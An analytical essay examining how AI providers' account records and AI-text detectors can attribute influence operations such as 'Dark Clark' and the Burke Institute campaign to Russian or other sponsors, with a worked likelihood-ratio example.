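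The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and asked mostly for comments in English, which they posted on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. They told ChatGPT to hide linguistic clues that they were Russian. Investigators without access to the prompts often rely on such clues, including missing articles and literally translated idioms. A model can remove these from a comment in seconds, so their absence is no longer much evidence that a native speaker wrote it. The instruction to hide them, which only OpenAI could see, is strong evidence that the operators intended to deceive.

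The operators were less careful with the website. One article about German politics mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and "traffic-light coalition" is the German name for an alliance of the parties whose colours are red, yellow and green. OpenAI concluded that someone had probably written the article in a Slavic language and machine-translated it.

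None of the articles on the site came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of material published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. A detector would probably have correctly labelled most of these copies as human-written, but a web search for a few sentences from each article would have been far more useful.

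OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, but it also found traces of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. It could not determine how these people, the institute and the Russian operators were related. The account records mainly show that the operators promoted the institute, which does not establish that they ran it.

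The institute denied the allegations. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it "strongly rejects" a report by the French newspaper *Le Monde* that drew on OpenAI's findings, and says its library has "full source attribution". The misattributed articles seem to contradict that description. But the institute cannot examine the prompts and account data that the Russian part of the accusation is based on.

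### "Russia-linked" and "directed by the Russian state"

Operators can be in Russia without working for the government. They might be intelligence service employees, contractors with a state client, or a private company seeking one. Accounts of these cases often blur these differences. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calls the Burke campaign "pro-Russia", which describes its message more than its sponsor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) presents the October report as an example of what "state actors" can do with AI, although OpenAI had not attributed Dark Clark to a specific actor and thought the Iranian operation looked commercial. Dubrovsky's *The Kremlin's “Dark Clark”*, a Russian-language article for Radio Svoboda, goes further and credits Russia's special services with inventing Mia Clark.

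Some indirect evidence connects Dark Clark to the Russian state. OpenAI found signs of a link between Dark Clark and Politology, a network that grew out of the operations of the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. The operators had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and had claimed credit for activities that others had linked to it, including an invented story that President Javier Milei of Argentina had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Lautman cites an investigation by the journalism group Forbidden Stories and its partners, who concluded from leaked documents that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, had taken over Politology.

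The first step is the weakest. These operators have claimed other people's successes before, so their claim to the Milei story may also be false. A rival contractor might also ask a chatbot about Politology. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both.

A reader might put the chance that Dark Clark belonged to Politology at 60% and the chance that the SVR controlled Politology at 90%. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are true is 54%. Even if both are true, the SVR might have funded the organisation without ordering this campaign.

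OpenAI had more evidence for a disclosure in June 2026. It reported that a group of accounts likely to be from China appeared to be working for provincial-level government clients (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement*). This is a claim about a sponsor, but it is narrower than attributing the work to China as a whole, since a provincial office can commission work without the national leadership's knowledge.

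### Account records and detector scores compared

| | Detector score | OpenAI's account records |
|---|---|---|
| Did a machine write the text? | An estimate, with an error rate that depends on the kind of text | Direct evidence, if the published text matches an output |
| Which model? | Usually no evidence | Direct evidence for OpenAI's models, none for others |
| Who ran the model? | No evidence | Accounts, languages, connections and requests, but often no name |
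| Who was the sponsor? | No evidence | Occasional clues in prompts and internal reports |
| Who can check? | Anyone with the text and the same detector | OpenAI and whoever it chooses to show |

Provider records are much better evidence than detector results on every question except the last, the rate of false positives. A detector's user can measure how often it flags human writing, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure how often the company mistakes an ordinary customer for part of an operation, because outsiders don't have a sample of its decisions with known correct answers.

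Outsiders have confirmed much of what these operations did in public. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake Iranian authors in the Middle East Monitor, according to NPR. The British outlet has since taken down their author pages. The Burke Institute's list of affiliates included at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that none of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being one of its partners.

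These checks support OpenAI's account of the deception, but they don't show that the people using the accounts were in Russia or Iran. In the Burke case, the best corroboration of a Russian origin comes from Meta, which disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has its own account data and found an attempt, which OpenAI had not reported, to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on academic hosting sites. *International Burke Institute* (Šlerka, 2026) cites both companies for the claim that the institute is part of a Russian operation. The two companies are not fully independent sources, though, because Meta acted after reviewing information from OpenAI.

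### Reasons to trust the disclosures, and reasons for doubt

OpenAI has corrected itself in public. In 2024 it placed "Stop News", an operation of Russian origin aimed at Africa and the UK, in Category 3, largely because British websites seemed to have formed partnerships with it. VIGINUM, the French agency, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content without the site owners' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to Category 2. The correction is a good sign, but it concerned websites that anyone could visit, and outsiders would find it much harder to detect an error in OpenAI's reading of its own logs.

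The company also states its uncertainty, as it did about the people in Israel and the link to Politology. It dismissed some of the successes the operators had claimed and rated their comments as having almost no reach, which suggests it isn't inflating the threat.

The first objection is that outsiders can't see the raw logs. OpenAI chooses which prompts to quote, so readers can't tell whether the rest of an account's history supports the same conclusion. The company has reasons to withhold the logs, including the privacy of wrongly suspected users and the risk of teaching operators how it finds them. It could still let an independent auditor examine a case under a confidentiality agreement, or publish dated prompts next to the public posts they produced.

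A second objection is that OpenAI had a commercial interest in the June disclosure, which described Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices in the US. OpenAI needs those data centres, and as Wright's headline suggests, the report helped politicians who wanted to portray opposition to them as a Chinese plot. The report also covered false claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* does call the debate "legitimate", and the company judged the campaign's reach to be minimal, but people could still use the report against Americans who worry about their electricity bills.

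OpenAI also has an interest in playing down how much its product helps influence operations. Its conclusion that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines resembled operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier, fits that interest but may well be true. The Category 5 rating goes against that interest, so it is somewhat more credible as a sincere judgement.

The third objection is that OpenAI's records cover only its own service. Stop News used other companies' tools to make videos, and OpenAI could not confirm which. In July 2026, according to Lautman, investigators at INPACT found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude in the Central African Republic, but they did not establish a connection to Dark Clark. If an operator hosts an open-weight model, as the people behind Storm-1516 probably did, there may be no provider records. The 30 operations that OpenAI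 has exposed include only groups that used its products and got caught, so their habits may not be typical.

Anthropic's disclosures have similar limits. In April 2025 the company reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to manage about 100 fake personas on Facebook and X. Claude also decided when the personas should comment on, share or like other people's posts. A like contains no text, so a detector could not find this use of a model either. Anthropic thought the activity resembled state-affiliated campaigns but had not confirmed that a government was involved.

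The evidence improves when two providers can compare cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic had exposed that year to the actor behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI credits Anthropic's detailed reporting for the match, and neither company could have followed the actor from one model to the other using only its own logs. Brandt argues that AI companies should publish such reports routinely, as social media companies have learned to do, partly so that journalists and researchers can use them as leads. That seems the right use for them, because a lead is valuable even if nobody can check the logs, as long as someone then looks for evidence elsewhere.

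### How investigators grade an attribution

Courts have rules for deciding which evidence to admit. Investigators outside court have no binding equivalent, but James Pamment and Victoria Smith proposed a framework in *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022), a report for two research centres that work on strategic communication and hybrid threats. It sorts the evidence into three types:

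- Technical evidence consists of digital traces such as internet addresses, domain registrations and account data.
- Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, including their tactics and routines.
- Contextual evidence covers the content, the political setting and whose interests the operation serves.

The framework also separates open sources, which anyone can consult, from proprietary ones held by companies and classified ones held by governments. A final assessment covers the legal and ethical consequences of naming someone.

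Dark Clark's connections through VPNs are technical evidence from a proprietary source. Its hiring of unwitting staff is behavioural evidence, and OpenAI compared it to a 2020 Russian operation that had posed as an independent news outlet. Its hostility to Ukraine is contextual evidence. This is the easiest of the three to imitate, and many people in Latin America criticise Ukraine independently of Russia.

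US intelligence agencies follow a standard that gives words for probability a numerical range: "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts state their confidence separately, as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of their sources. A judgement can be "very likely" with only moderate confidence if it depends on one source that nobody else can examine. OpenAI's August report uses "very likely" without defining it, so it may not mean 80% to 95%.

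The public evidence supports high confidence that the Dark Clark operators used ChatGPT, moderate confidence that they were in Russia, and low confidence that they belonged to Politology. There is even less support for the claim that the SVR directed the campaign. OpenAI has seen the logs, so it may be justified in having more confidence on some of these points.

A detector result fits better as behavioural evidence than as technical evidence, even though software produces it. It is a sign that a network uses a model to write its posts, but it gives no information about servers or accounts. Many kinds of people now use models this way, so the behaviour is a poor guide to who runs the network.

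Suppose that 80% of Russian-run networks and 60% of other networks generate their posts with a model, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 90 for machine authorship. The detector would flag 72% of posts from Russian-run networks (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.01) and 54% of posts from other networks, so the flag has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 as evidence that a network is Russian. Even a perfect detector would give about the same ratio (0.8/0.6), because almost all the uncertainty comes from how many other people use models in the same way.
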